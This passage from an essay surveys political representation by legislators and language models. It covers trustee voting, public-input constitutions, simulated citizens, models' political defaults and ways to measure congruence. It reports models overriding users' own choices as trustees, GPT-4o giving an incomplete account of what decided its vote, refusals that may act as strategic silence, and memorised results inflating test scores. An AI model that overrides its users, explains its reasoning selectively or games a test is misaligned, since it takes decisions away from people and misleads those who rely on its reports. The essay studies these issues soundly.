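and the trustee votes for the option with the higher value. (A second version scores six five-year periods and gives later ones less weight.)

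One fictional voter, Maria, is a Republican who cares for her elderly parents. As her delegate, Claude voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it scored a yes at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no at 75 and 50. The two options are equal when

$$55 + 15w = 75 - 25w$$

which gives a *w* of 0.5. Claude therefore votes yes for Maria if the long term counts for more than half.

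Another voter, Margaret, is a conservative in poor health who supports her family. As her delegate, GPT-4o voted against a state pension for everyone over 65. As her trustee, it gave yes scores of 85 and 90 and no scores of 50 and 40, so yes wins however the two scores are weighted. Here the vote changed because the researchers asked what would benefit Margaret instead of how she would vote. GPT-4o explained the scores by citing her finances and health, but it left out the belief in self-reliance that had decided its vote as her delegate.

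On contested topics, the study has no correct answer. It measures how often a vote matches the model's default, which is the answer the model gives without any voter's biography. Moving from delegate to a trustee focused on the long term raised this agreement from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. The change was greatest for voters whose predicted opinions differed most from the defaults:

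| Fictional voters | Delegate's votes matching the model's default | Trustee's votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

On the other five topics, *From Delegates to Trustees* counts a vote as better if it agrees with expert consensus. Trustees mostly did better by this standard. For Republican voters, agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini was an exception, because its votes on tariffs and genetically modified food changed with the wording.

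This improvement is weaker evidence of good judgment than it seems, because the models' defaults already matched the experts on nearly all of these statements. A model that fell back on its own opinion would improve just as much. To distinguish good judgment from reliance on the model's own opinion, researchers would need topics on which the model's default is wrong. The definition of a better vote is also debatable. Even if experts agree that vaccines are safe, whether schools should exclude unvaccinated children is partly a question about parents' rights.

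The study's voters are fictional and haven't discussed any topic, so the study can't show how well either role works on topics a real public hasn't discussed. Nobody can ask Maria, one of these voters, whether she would have been grateful for the yes vote.

### Training a model on what the public said

Another approach is to build public input into the model that everyone uses. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early attempt in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for how a chatbot should behave and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers used the most widely accepted rules to write a constitution, then trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's constitution of the time. Everything else about the training was the same.

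To choose the rules, the researchers sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and multiplied the share of each group that agreed with a rule. A rule needed a score of about 0.723 to get in. If both groups liked it equally, each had to support it by

$$\sqrt{0.723} \approx 85\%$$

A rule with 95% support in one group and 60% in the other would score 0.57 and fail, even though most people in both groups wanted it. The threshold therefore gave each group something close to a veto, which answers much of the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The drawback is that the constitution leaves out rules that divided people.

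The model trained on public input showed less social bias than the other model in all nine categories of a standard test. Huang and colleagues also gave both models questions from American opinion surveys. These topics were new to the process, because the participants had discussed how a chatbot should behave, not public policy. The model trained on public input matched people's answers slightly less well than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group from very conservative to very liberal.

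The researchers think this happened because the model refused to give opinions more often. The public's rules strongly emphasize impartiality, and the survey measure counts a refusal as unlike a human answer. These refusals may be what participants wanted. If people want a chatbot to stay out of politics, a model that declines to take sides on a policy represents their wishes about chatbots, though not their opinions on the policy.

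Huang and colleagues had no direct way to measure whether the model followed the public's rules, so this is less certain. *C3AI* (2025) also notes that nobody had investigated how closely models trained this way follow a specific principle.

Asking the public takes time and money, so some researchers simulate the public's answers. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes training a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a larger Llama model played six citizens with profiles drawn from US census data. Each citizen chose between two outcomes, such as the United States adopting a carbon tax or the reader receiving a kayak. The small model's choices matched the assembly's majority on 73.2% of test questions before training and 90.6% afterwards.

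The test questions were new pairings of outcomes that also appeared in training. All 12,746 questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average. A model that had learned roughly where each outcome ranked could answer a new pairing without knowing anything about a new topic.

The assembly is also an unreliable substitute for the public. If 60% of all possible simulated citizens prefer one outcome, a random six of them will have a majority for it only 54% of the time. They will tie 28% of the time and have a majority for the other outcome 18% of the time. The six also never discussed anything with each other, as members of a real citizens' assembly do.

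Simulated citizens often answer policy questions very differently from real ones, even when there are hundreds of them. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 simulated Koreans eight questions about Korean policy and compared the answers with national surveys. Across six models, including GPT-6 Sol, the simulated share taking a given side differed from the survey share by 23 to 31 percentage points on average. Adding a full life story to people's demographic details did not make GPT-6 Sol more accurate. When the surveys showed that one demographic group favoured a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

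Letting the simulated citizens talk to one another didn't help. In groups of six, 35% to 50% of them changed sides over three rounds. But in five of the six models, the groups ended up in nearly the same place when Jang and colleagues kept each citizen from seeing what the others had written, so persuasion doesn't seem to explain the changes in those models. The researchers then built agents from the records of 498 real people surveyed for a 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors. These agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how its opinions changed. At present, a simulated assembly is a poor way to find out what people would think after deliberating.

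### Whose views are models' own answers closest to?

Most people who consult a chatbot get its default answers, which are not based on a biography or an assembly. Questionnaire studies usually place these defaults on the left. *POW* (2025) finds that most models take left-wing and liberal positions by default, and that later models do so more strongly. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) finds that models support a larger welfare state, environmental protection and a liberal society, but have hardly any clear position on law and order.

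*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compares such answers with votes on actual proposals in Switzerland. Barmettler gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss parliamentary candidates also answer. The models tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and the Greens and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. Barmettler then gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and told them to vote yes or no. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time. The other eight tended to agree most with the Centre and the Liberals, two parties of the centre and centre-right.

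A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict how it would vote in the referendums. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a specific bill has costs. This caution would move them away from left-wing parties, which more often want change. Neither the questionnaire nor the referendum votes alone are enough to tell whose views a model is closest to.

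The eight models matched the national result in 79% of referendums on average. Swiss senators match their own cantons about two-thirds of the time, so the models seem to do better. However, a model may have read the results. GPT-5.4 matched the result in 98% of all the referendums. In the 13 closest, where the winning side had 55% of the vote or less, GPT-5.4 and the next-best model each got 12 right, while the other six models were right only 55% of the time. Such a high score on close votes suggests that the top two models remembered the results rather than predicted them from an understanding of Swiss opinion.

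Barmettler calls memorised results the most serious problem with this comparison and checks votes held after a model's release. Command A matched the public on six of eight such votes, and Llama 4 Maverick on five of eight. Their combined rate of 69% is close to the senators' rate, but with so few votes it could easily be luck.

Some models also agreed with the public without following its opinion. xAI's Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they were progressive or conservative, and still matched the public 60% of the time. GPT-5.4's scores imply that the Swiss rejected between 24 and 26 of the proposals, so a model that always voted no would have matched at least half the results. Swiss senators' congruence figures can also count agreement that doesn't come from following public opinion.

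The language of the question mattered too. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages for 98% of the referendums, but Mistral Large did so for only half. French-speaking and German-speaking voters could therefore get opposite advice from the same model on the same proposal.

A newer model did worse in South Korea. Jang and colleagues gave the eight policy questions to GPT-6 Sol without a persona, as a comparison for their simulated citizens. It sided with the public's majority on four questions, sided against it on three, and split almost evenly on the other. Its answers were far more one-sided than the public's. On one climate strategy question, the model chose the position taken by 70% of Koreans only 1% of the time. This is a small test, with eight questions and two permitted answers each, but it gives no sign that a newer model automatically comes closer to public opinion.

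Models can also avoid taking a position when the task allows it. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examines what six models wrote about 107 propositions from the Swedish election of 2026. GPT usually wrote balanced text, and did so consistently on 77 issues. Grok mostly wrote in favour of the proposition on 50, and DeepSeek on 38. No model mostly wrote against any of them. The propositions came from different political directions, so this may reflect a tendency to support whatever the prompt proposes. Grok's supportive texts in Sweden and its no votes in Switzerland suggest that the task can affect a model's apparent position as much as the policy does.

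On the Swiss questionnaire, leading models from different developers also agreed with each other slightly more than politicians from the same party did (92% compared with 89%). The public may therefore hear less disagreement from many chatbots than from politicians in a single party.

### Does matching public opinion give a model authority?

A model that agreed with the majority on every question could still lack any right to decide for people, just as a neighbour who always knows how you will vote isn't entitled to fill in your ballot. Alaska's legislators, by contrast, had the authority to pass the wolf-hunting law against the wishes of many of their districts, because voters had elected them. Improving a model's predictions does not give it that authority.

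One reply is that authority can come from a fair procedure. Huang and colleagues draw on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that AI needs principles that people widely regard as fair, chosen by a process that gives no one an arbitrary advantage. People might then accept the result even where they disagree with it. This is a good argument for letting the public help write a chatbot's rules, but a less convincing one for letting the chatbot settle policies the participants never discussed, such as pensions. The participants agreed only to rules for the chatbot, and most of the people who would have to live with its conclusions didn't take part.

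Another reply is that individuals can consent to being represented. People authorise lawyers to act for them, and Anthis and colleagues cite proposals for AI "agent advocates" that would serve one person in the same way. Someone who chooses an agent, instructs it and can dismiss it has given it some authority. But that authority covers only the person's own share of a decision. It also doesn't obviously extend to subjects the person never mentioned, and it is weakest for a trustee like Margaret's, which votes against what she would choose. *From Delegates to Trustees* recommends telling users when a system acts as a trustee, and warns that widespread use of such systems could give model providers a lot of decision-making power.

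Many theorists of deliberative democracy would say that consent is not enough, because a collective decision gets its legitimacy from people exchanging reasons before making it. When agents exchange reasons on people's behalf, those people miss the chance to be persuaded. Anthis and colleagues found that participants changed their policy views more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent spoke for them. They recommend using agents to amplify human input rather than replace it.

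The most modest reply is that models should only inform the people who decide. Jarrett and colleagues say their representatives are for simulating discussions and should not replace human accountability, and Jang and colleagues suggest using simulated deliberation to find arguments people might miss. A model that only gives advice doesn't need the authority to decide, but it can still affect the outcome. According to figures Barmettler cites, 67% of users of the voting advice website behind the Swiss questionnaire said it had influenced their vote. Eight of the 48 referendums were decided by less than three percentage points.

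## What corrects a representative who has guessed wrong?

A representative who takes a position constituents reject may have misjudged what they wanted, or may have known and acted on something else. Better information can correct a misjudgment, but it does little to change the behavior of a representative who already knew. Roll-call votes don't show which of these happened, so researchers have asked politicians what they think their constituents want.

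### How well politicians know their constituents

Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, collected 3,765 survey responses from American state legislators and candidates in 2012 and 2014. Politicians estimated what percentage of people in their district would agree with various policies, and the researchers compared these estimates with a large survey of the public. These are the results for 2014:

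| Policy | Support in the average district | Politicians' average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84% | 48% |
| Ban on assault rifles | 57% | 39% |
| Same-sex marriage | 57% | 50% |
| Abortion always legal as a matter of choice | 55% | 46% |
| Legal status for illegal immigrants who have worked and paid taxes | 46% | 37% |
| Religious exemptions for employers from covering birth control | 44% | 47% |
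| Police power to question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38% | 50% |

On every issue, politicians thought their districts were more conservative than they really were. Republicans were further off than Democrats, underestimating support for same-sex marriage by about 15 points, while Democrats underestimated it by about 2. But Democrats also overestimated conservatism on most issues, so wishful thinking can't be the whole explanation. Broockman and Skovron suspect that politicians judge opinion partly by who contacts them. In 2008, Republican citizens were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their member of Congress to express an opinion.

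Elections don't seem to correct these errors. Sitting legislators made much the same mistakes as other candidates, and a follow-up survey after the 2012 election found that the mistakes persisted. A candidate who wins learns how many voters preferred them to their opponent, but little about what voters think of background checks.

The result on background checks also complicates Matsusaka's finding that legislators often vote with their ideology against large majorities in their districts. The researchers estimated that support for background checks was above 70% in every district, yet the average politician thought the public was about evenly divided. Some of the legislators in Matsusaka's data who voted against a large majority may not have known it existed.

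In *Pathways to Substantive Representation*, Lucas, Sheffer and Loewen (2024) asked more than 700 Canadian mayors and councillors for their own opinions on nine issues and what they thought most local residents believed. They compared the answers with local estimates from a survey of about 10,000 citizens. The politicians agreed with the local majority 68% of the time and correctly identified its view 66% of the time. Asking politicians for their own opinions would therefore have revealed the majority view about as reliably as asking them what residents thought.

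Immigration was different. Only a third of the public wanted their municipality to encourage more immigrants to settle there. Nearly half of the politicians judged local opinion correctly, but fewer than a quarter agreed with it, so at least a fifth must have known what the public thought and disagreed.

Lucas and colleagues also sorted politicians by whether they agreed with the local majority, and whether they judged its view correctly, on most of the nine issues. About two-thirds of those who usually disagreed with the majority also usually misjudged it (22% of all politicians, against 11% who usually disagreed but judged it correctly). Ignorance may therefore be the more common problem, but the misjudgment could also result from the disagreement, because people tend to assume that others share their views. A politician who misjudged the majority for that reason could learn the truth and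 go on disagreeing. Politicians elected in partisan contests were better at identifying the local majority's view than those elected without party labels, but no more likely to agree with it.

### Issues that have never gone to a vote

A Swiss study comes closer to covering unasked questions because only some of its issues had recently gone to a national vote. Helfer, Wäspi and Varone (2021), in *Does Direct Democracy Enhance Politicians’ Perceptions of Constituents’ Opinions?*, put nine proposals to 4,677 citizens, such as raising the pension age to 67 and buying new fighter jets. They then asked 97 members of parliament to estimate support in their cantons. They scored each estimate's accuracy as 100 minus its error in percentage points.

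The average accuracy was 76. Helfer and colleagues give a score of 75 for someone who picks a number between 0 and 100 at random. That is correct when opinion is evenly split, but the score falls to 71 when 70% of people are on one side. Someone who always answered "50%" would score at least 80 wherever support was between 30% and 70%.

Legislators' accuracy was 80.5 on proposals that had gone to a vote in the previous six years and 72.8 on the rest, where they missed by an average of about 27 points. Part of the difference may come from the kind of proposal that reaches a ballot, since a referendum campaign publicizes the issue before the vote produces a result.

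Even after a vote, the legislators were off by nearly 20 points on average. Those who disagreed with the majority in their canton were about 11 points less accurate than those who agreed, and an earlier vote on the issue did not clearly reduce this gap. Many also did not intend to follow public opinion closely. On a scale from 0 (follow citizens' preferences exactly) to 10 (follow one's own convictions while pursuing citizens' interests), they placed themselves at 8.3 on average.

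### Telling legislators before they vote

In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, Butler and Nickerson (2011) surveyed 10,690 New Mexico residents about the governor's spending proposals before a special session of the state legislature in the summer of 2008. They sent half of the legislators, chosen at random, the results for their own districts. Those legislators were "much more likely to vote in line with constituent opinion" than the others. Because the selection was random, differences in legislators' ideology or ambition are unlikely to explain this.

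Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, reanalysed the experiment and concluded that legislators had passed the results on to colleagues, which would have doubled the total effect. In 2016 he corrected a coding error that had made all legislators look equally close in ideology, and the evidence was then too weak to conclude that second-hand information had changed anyone's vote. The original finding, about legislators who received the results directly, doesn't depend on his analysis.

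The experiment shows that some legislators vote against their districts because they don't know what their districts want. But it covered only one state's spending proposals in one short session, and legislators may hold firmer views on subjects like abortion. Learning about the public also doesn't always change politicians' minds. Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimate how many constituents are struggling financially, and that correcting this mistake did not change their opinions. The two results are compatible because Thal's politicians learned about people's circumstances, while New Mexico's learned which proposals people supported.

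### MPs who learned and went quiet

The Brexit referendum of June 2016 gave British MPs unusually clear information about what their constituents wanted. In *The effect of legislative misalignment on the representation of constituency interests*, Levonyan and Nedregård studied MPs who had supported remaining in the European Union but represented constituencies that voted to leave. They compared how these MPs' speeches changed after the referendum with how speeches changed among pro-Remain MPs whose constituencies had also voted Remain. The comparison removes the effect of events that influenced both groups equally, such as Parliament spending more time on Brexit.

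MPs who were out of step took part substantially less in EU debates and did not make up for it by speaking more on other subjects. When they did discuss the EU, they avoided taking a position and used less extreme language. They also avoided mentioning their constituencies, according to another summary of the study by Nedregård. Information changed what these MPs said but did not lead them to advocate for their constituents.

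*Divergent preferences and legislative speeches on Brexit* seems to contradict this. It finds that MPs who defied their country or constituency were "rather communicative" in the debates after the referendum, while those who defied their party kept quiet. This and the previous finding could both be true if MPs at odds with their constituencies had talked about Europe so much before the vote that they could cut back and still speak more than their colleagues.

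People can vote against a representative who knows their views and ignores them, but few did so over Brexit. Hanretty, English and Mellon (2021), in *Members of Parliament Are Minimally Accountable for Their Issue Stances*, found that people who disagreed with their MP about Brexit were only 3 percentage points less likely to vote for that MP. If voters barely punish disagreement on the dominant issue of the period, they are unlikely to punish it on an issue few have noticed. Where the law allows a referendum, voters can overturn a decision and keep the representative, as Alaskans did over wolf hunting.

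### Correcting a model's forecast with a random sample

Models can go wrong in the same two ways, and a developer can check for each by asking the model to forecast public opinion and, separately, to give its own answer. A wrong forecast means the model lacks accurate information about what people think. If the forecast is right but the model's own answer is the opposite, more information about the public won't help.

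A fairly small survey can correct a wrong forecast. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of adults would extend assisted dying to people who are severely ill but not dying. From the age, education and similar details of a million adults, the model predicts that 70% would say yes. An interviewer then asks 1,000 randomly chosen adults, and 58% say yes. The model had predicted 71% for those same 1,000 people, which was 13 points too high, so the corrected estimate for all adults is 70 − 13 = 57%.

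In general, the corrected estimate is

$$\bar{p}_{\text{file}} + \left(\bar{y}_{\text{survey}} - \bar{p}_{\text{survey}}\right)$$

The first term is the model's average prediction for everyone in the large file. The bracket is the average real answer in the survey minus the model's average prediction for the same people. If the model's predictions are too high by the same amount for everyone, the bracket cancels the error. If the model had predicted 90% for the file and 91% for the sample, the estimate would still be 57%.

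The estimate is 57% and not the survey's own 58% because the sample happened to include slightly too many of the kinds of people the model expects to say yes. The large file reveals this, and the correction removes it. The model therefore makes the survey more precise, but only to the extent that it can tell who will say yes and who won't. If its predictions explain a share *R*² of the variation in people's answers, and the large file is big enough, a survey of *n* people is worth about

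$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 - R^2}$$

At an *R*² of 0.10, 1,000 interviews give the precision of about 1,111, and the margin of error in our example falls from 3.1 points to 2.9. At an *R*² of 0.40, they give the precision of about 1,667, and the margin falls to 2.4 points.

Lai Wei and Yifei Zhu measured the gain on real surveys in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*. For 37 opinion questions from the 2022 General Social Survey, they combined the answers of up to 3,544 people with census-style records for more than 3 million. On average, ordinary statistical models trained on earlier years' answers improved the survey as much as 7.5% more interviews would have. The equivalent figure was 6.5% for models trained on part of the 2022 survey and 2.8% for the best language model. Gains were above 20% for a few questions, including marijuana legalisation.

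A question nobody has asked before has no earlier answers to train on. On these averages, adding a model's predictions to 1,000 interviews about it would help as much as 28 to 65 more interviews, so for now the interviews provide nearly all of the correction. Wei and Zhu used fairly small language models, such as GPT-5-mini, and gave them only demographic and economic details about each person. A stronger model with fuller information might add more.

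Correcting the national figure can still leave the figures for individual groups wrong. Suppose 30% of the people in our example live in the countryside, and the model is 20 points too high for them and 10 points too high for everyone else. The average error is 13 points, as before. Subtracting 13 gives the right national total, but leaves the rural estimate 7 points too high and the urban one 3 points too low. To fix both, the developer needs enough interviews in each group. The method also can't make up for people who refuse to take part, if their opinions differ from those of similar people who do take part.

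### Correcting a forecast without asking

A developer with no survey on a question might correct a model's guess using its errors on questions that people have answered. Nobody seems to have tried this on Broockman and Skovron's politicians, but the published averages are enough for a rough test. Shifting the politicians' estimate on each of the seven issues from 2014 in the liberal direction, by their average error on the other six, reduces the typical error from 13.5 points to about 9.

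The borrowed correction helps because the politicians' errors all ran in the same direction. But the errors differed greatly in size, so the correction makes the estimates worse on two of the seven issues. For birth control exemptions, an error of under 4 points grows to nearly 12. The corrected estimate for background checks is still 26 points too low. The test also requires knowing which answer is conservative, which may not be obvious on a new question.

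The same approach should reduce a model's errors on new questions if the model consistently leans one way. It would help less with errors that arise when a group departs from its usual outlook, because those can go in either direction.

### Asking, hedging and declining

A chatbot working for one person can ask that person, which takes far less effort than a survey. Suppose a wrong choice would waste an hour of the user's time, and answering a question would take a minute. If the answer settles the matter, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 60. An assistant that underestimates how often it is wrong will ask too rarely. Frequent questions are also annoying, and on a subject the user has never considered, the reply may be effectively random, like the survey answers Converse described.

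When people can't be asked a question, a model's forecast of their answer can still come with an error range. Kim and Lee's system was usually off by more than 10 percentage points on questions absent from its data. If such a system forecasts that 55% of people support a policy, a range that usually contains the true figure has to run from below 45% to above 65%, so it doesn't show which side has the majority. The range doesn't improve accuracy, but it lets a legislator or journalist see that they shouldn't rely on the forecast. A developer can work out how wide the range should be from the model's errors on held-out questions, though the range will be too narrow if a new question is harder to forecast than those.

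A model can also decline to take a side. This prevents it from giving millions of people the same wrong answer, and makes sense when the model has little idea what people think. But users who wanted help don't get it. If the model is representing people in a decision, declining usually favours whatever rule is already in force.

Declining to answer can also conceal a disagreement. Levonyan and Nedregård warn that an MP's silence may be a strategic withdrawal and not a sign of moderate views. A chatbot's refusal is similarly ambiguous, because the developer may have trained it to avoid subjects where it can't judge opinion or subjects where its answer would cause complaints. Testers could check which questions the model declines. If they are mostly questions on which it forecasts opinion badly, ignorance is a reasonable explanation. If it forecasts opinion well on those questions and the answers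 it does give to them are unpopular, the refusals look more like the MPs' strategic silence.

### Retraining

Retraining on people's new answers can deal with both causes of error, because it can teach the model what people think and change what the model does with that knowledge. Voters have no equivalent power over a legislator's convictions and can only replace the legislator. But retraining brings a model closer to the public only if the developer wants its answers to follow public opinion. A developer who trained the model to put some other principle first may look at the new answers and leave the model unchanged.

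New answers help most with the question people were asked, as they did for Kim and Lee's system. They may not help with the next new kind of question, just as more answers about dialysis didn't help with questions about lethal drugs. Retraining can also change answers that were already right, judging by the side effects Liu and colleagues found, so a developer has to test the whole model again.

If people hear a chatbot's view before giving their own, they may follow it, as some Swiss voters seem to follow their legislators. Retraining the chatbot on these people's answers may then reinforce its original mistake.

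### What each remedy costs

| Remedy | Main cost | Cause of error it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Sending legislators local survey results | A survey large enough to cover each district, finished before the vote | Knowing and acting otherwise |
| Voting a legislator out | A wait of up to several years, and a choice that covers every other issue as well | Not knowing, since the successor may misjudge opinion too |
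| Correcting a forecast with a random sample | Often a thousand or more interviews for each question | Knowing and acting otherwise |
| Asking the user | The user's time and patience | Acting otherwise, if the model overrides the reply |
| Stating uncertainty | A less definite answer | Both |
| Declining to take a side | No answer for the user, and often a win for the existing rule | Both |
| Retraining on new answers | New data, another round of testing and possible side effects | Not knowing, on kinds of question still missing from the data |

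No developer can afford to survey people on everything they ask a chatbot, so developers have to choose which questions to survey. A developer could use error estimates like those of Gong and colleagues to focus interviews on questions where the model is most likely to be wrong about public opinion. That would miss questions where the model forecasts public opinion correctly but gives a different answer itself. To find those, the developer could start by listing every question where the model's own answer differs from its forecast of the majority's, which requires no interviews.

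## How could a model's representation on new questions be measured?

Comparing a model's own answers with its forecasts shows a developer where to look for problems, but it doesn't show how often the model takes a position that most people reject. To measure that, a tester needs new questions, people's answers to them, and a way to score how well the model's answers match. Political scientists have mainly used two scores, congruence and responsiveness, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same votes.

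### Responsive legislators who miss the majority

Suppose 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75% of voters in five districts support a law, and each legislator votes for it only if local support is above 68%. The legislators from the 70% and 75% districts vote yes and the other three vote no. These votes follow opinion closely, since the yes votes come from the districts where support is highest. But most voters in every district support the law, so only two of the five legislators vote with the majority in their district.

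Researchers usually measure responsiveness by fitting a line to the votes:

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X$$

Here *X* is the share of the district in favour, and *Y* is 1 for a yes vote and 0 for a no vote. The slope *β* is the responsiveness. In the example it is 6, so each extra percentage point of support goes with a 6-point rise in the chance of a yes vote. If all five legislators had voted yes without checking what anyone thought, responsiveness would be 0 and congruence would be 100%.

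Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, compared the two measures using the 4,192 votes he had already matched with referendum results. He calculated both for each law in each chamber, giving 66 pairs. Responsiveness explained less than 1% of the variation in congruence. North Dakota's senate in 2015 had the highest responsiveness, at 6.71, but only 35.6% of its votes matched the senator's district. In California's senate in 1998, senators from districts that favored one law more were less likely to vote for it, yet 75% of the senators voted with their districts.

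Some of these slopes were estimated from a few dozen votes, so random error must account for part of the mismatch. But the mismatch also appeared when Matsusaka compared much larger groups. Legislators' congruence was far higher on laws that voters upheld than on laws that voters repealed, but their responsiveness was higher on the repealed laws (3.20 against 2.69).

Lax and Phillips found a similar split in *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), which compares state policies with opinion in each state. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents wanted it, but policy matched the majority only about half the time. This could happen if states generally adopted a policy only when much more than half the public supported it, as in the example of the five districts. Policy matched the majority more often on prominent issues.

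The choice of score can also change conclusions about whose opinions count. A study by Gilens and Page found American policy more responsive to the rich than to the poor. Matsusaka cites three later studies that measured congruence instead of responsiveness and found little difference between the groups, or even a difference in favor of the poor.

Responsiveness is useful for studying how policy adjusts over time, but a responsive change can still move policy further from what people want. Matsusaka imagines a state with an $11 minimum wage whose citizens first want $10 and later want $11. Raising the wage to $12 would be perfectly responsive, but leaving it at $11 would give them exactly what they want.

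A chatbot that gives everyone the same answers has no responsiveness across places, even if it matches the national majority every time. Testers of models more often report a correlation across questions, such as the 0.71 that Bafna and colleagues found between predicted and actual averages. A correlation can also misrepresent how often a model matches the majority. If a model forecast support of 37%, 42%, 47%, 52% and 57% in the five districts, its correlation with real opinion would be perfect, but it would name the right majority in only two of them. Correlation suited Bafna and colleagues' purpose, which was to help researchers rank possible survey questions. Congruence is the better measure of whether a model takes the majority's side.

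### Why matching on left and right isn't enough

Another shortcut is to place the public and its representative on a left-right scale and measure the distance between them. *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation* (Broockman, 2015) uses an imaginary district with five voters and five issues to show what can go wrong. Suppose each voter takes the liberal side on three issues and the conservative side on two, in combinations that give every issue a liberal majority of three to two. A legislator who votes liberal on all five issues matches the majority every time, but she scores as more liberal than any of her voters. To get the same score as them, she would have to vote against the majority on two issues.

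Broockman argues that such scales measure how consistently people take one side, and are a poor measure of what they want on any particular issue. Someone who wants a very left-wing health policy and a very right-wing immigration policy gets a score in the middle, as does someone who wants moderate policies on both. Ahler and Broockman argue in *The Delegate Paradox* that politicians can look more polarised than the public while representing it well, and that removing the apparent gap would probably make representation worse.

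Broockman asked 515 people about 12 issues and asked them again in a later survey. Answers on the same issue had an average correlation of 0.56 between surveys, compared with 0.13 for answers on different issues. This is evidence against one defence of the scales, which is that people have a consistent ideology obscured by careless answers to individual questions. If ideology plus random error explained the answers, a person's first answer on guns should predict their later answer on taxes about as well as it predicts their later answer on guns.

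Questionnaires that place chatbots to the left of the public therefore don't show on how many issues the chatbots misrepresent it. A developer who retrained a model until its average position matched the public's could make it less congruent, just as the legislator would become less congruent if she changed two votes to look more moderate.

### Scoring a divided public

Congruence treats a public that splits 55 to 45 the same as one that splits 95 to 5. Similar averages can also hide different distributions of opinion. Louwerse and Andeweg's *Measuring representation* gives a Dutch example from 1971, when voters for three religious parties averaged 3.76 on a seven-point abortion scale and their members of parliament averaged 3.57. Almost 45% of the voters chose one of the two extremes, but none of the members did.

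A tester can detect this by comparing whole distributions of answers. One method adds up how much the two distributions overlap at each point on the scale. Louwerse and Andeweg put the 2017 overlap between Dutch voters and members of parliament at 88.3%. Another method, earth mover's distance, measures the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

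Suppose people answer on a five-point scale from strongly against to strongly in favour:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Overlap with the public | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public | 40% | 10% | 0% | 10% | 40% | – | – |
| First model | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.8 points |
| Second model | 30% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 30% | 80% | 0.2 points |

All three have an average of 3, but only the second model represents the disagreement fairly. The distance also distinguishes small errors from large ones. If everyone in the public chose 5, a model that always chose 4 and a model that always chose 1 would both have zero overlap, but their distances would be 1 and 4.

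A chatbot that always takes the majority's side has perfect congruence but matches the distribution of opinion poorly, so the right score depends on what the model is used for. Congruence suits a model that must cast a single vote, while a distance between distributions suits one that describes public opinion or simulates a debate. Louwerse and Andeweg see a similar division in democratic theory. People who think policy should follow the majority tend to compare midpoints, while people who worry about minorities want parliament to contain the full spread of opinion.

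### Where the questions come from

A good score is of little use if the questions are unrepresentative. Most studies of how policy follows opinion start from existing polls and then look up what the government did. Barabas (2016), in *Democracy's Denominator*, started instead from hundreds of issues on the American national agenda between 1947 and 2000, and then looked for polls about them. Opinion was mostly unrelated to policy, and the relationship was negative on the most prominent issues, those that attracted media attention. Barabas also reviewed published work and found that the results depended on whether researchers had started from polls or from issues. Pollsters often hadn't asked about the specific options the government was considering.

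Tests of language models usually start from old surveys too, because the answers are already available and checked. These tests therefore leave out nearly every question that pollsters didn't ask. Barabas studied governments, so his results don't show which way this omission biases a model's score. But Morris and colleagues found much larger errors on newer and less prominent questions than on heavily polled ones, which suggests that testing on old surveys overstates models' accuracy.

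*Collective Representation in Congress* (2025) shows how to draw survey questions from Congress's agenda. Each summer, researchers chose five to seven of the most important bills, using newspapers and published lists of key votes. That autumn, they asked tens of thousands of Americans a short question about each bill, leaving out party names. Over 103 issues from 2006 to 2022, Congress did what the majority wanted 55% of the time.

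That is less impressive than it sounds. A majority supported 71% of the bills and Congress passed 49%. If the two had been unrelated, Congress would still have matched the majority on about

$$0.71 \times 0.49 + 0.29 \times 0.51 \approx 0.50$$

of them. And a model that supported every bill without reading it would have scored 71%. Grok's habit of supporting whatever proposition it had to write about in Sweden would have looked like a talent for representing Americans.

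Even an agenda leaves out some issues. In the same study, the researchers warn that they can't cover issues on which nobody introduced a bill, and that they have few obscure but controversial ones, where narrow interests may be most likely to win. They suspect that including every issue would raise the 55%, because so much existing law is uncontroversial and popular. For a chatbot, the closest thing to an agenda is the questions people ask it.

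### A protocol

Nobody seems to have combined questions drawn from an agenda, model answers recorded in advance, and a separate score for questions on which the public departs from its usual politics. The proposed protocol below draws on the designs above to do this.

1. Define the population of questions. For a chatbot, it could be every moral or policy question users ask in a given month. For a model that advises legislators, it could be every clause due for a vote in the next session.
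2. Draw questions from that population at random, and discard any that pollsters have already asked. People who don't work for the developer should write them up in neutral language.
3. Record the model's answers before any member of the public has answered, and register them publicly along with the prompts and the scoring rules.
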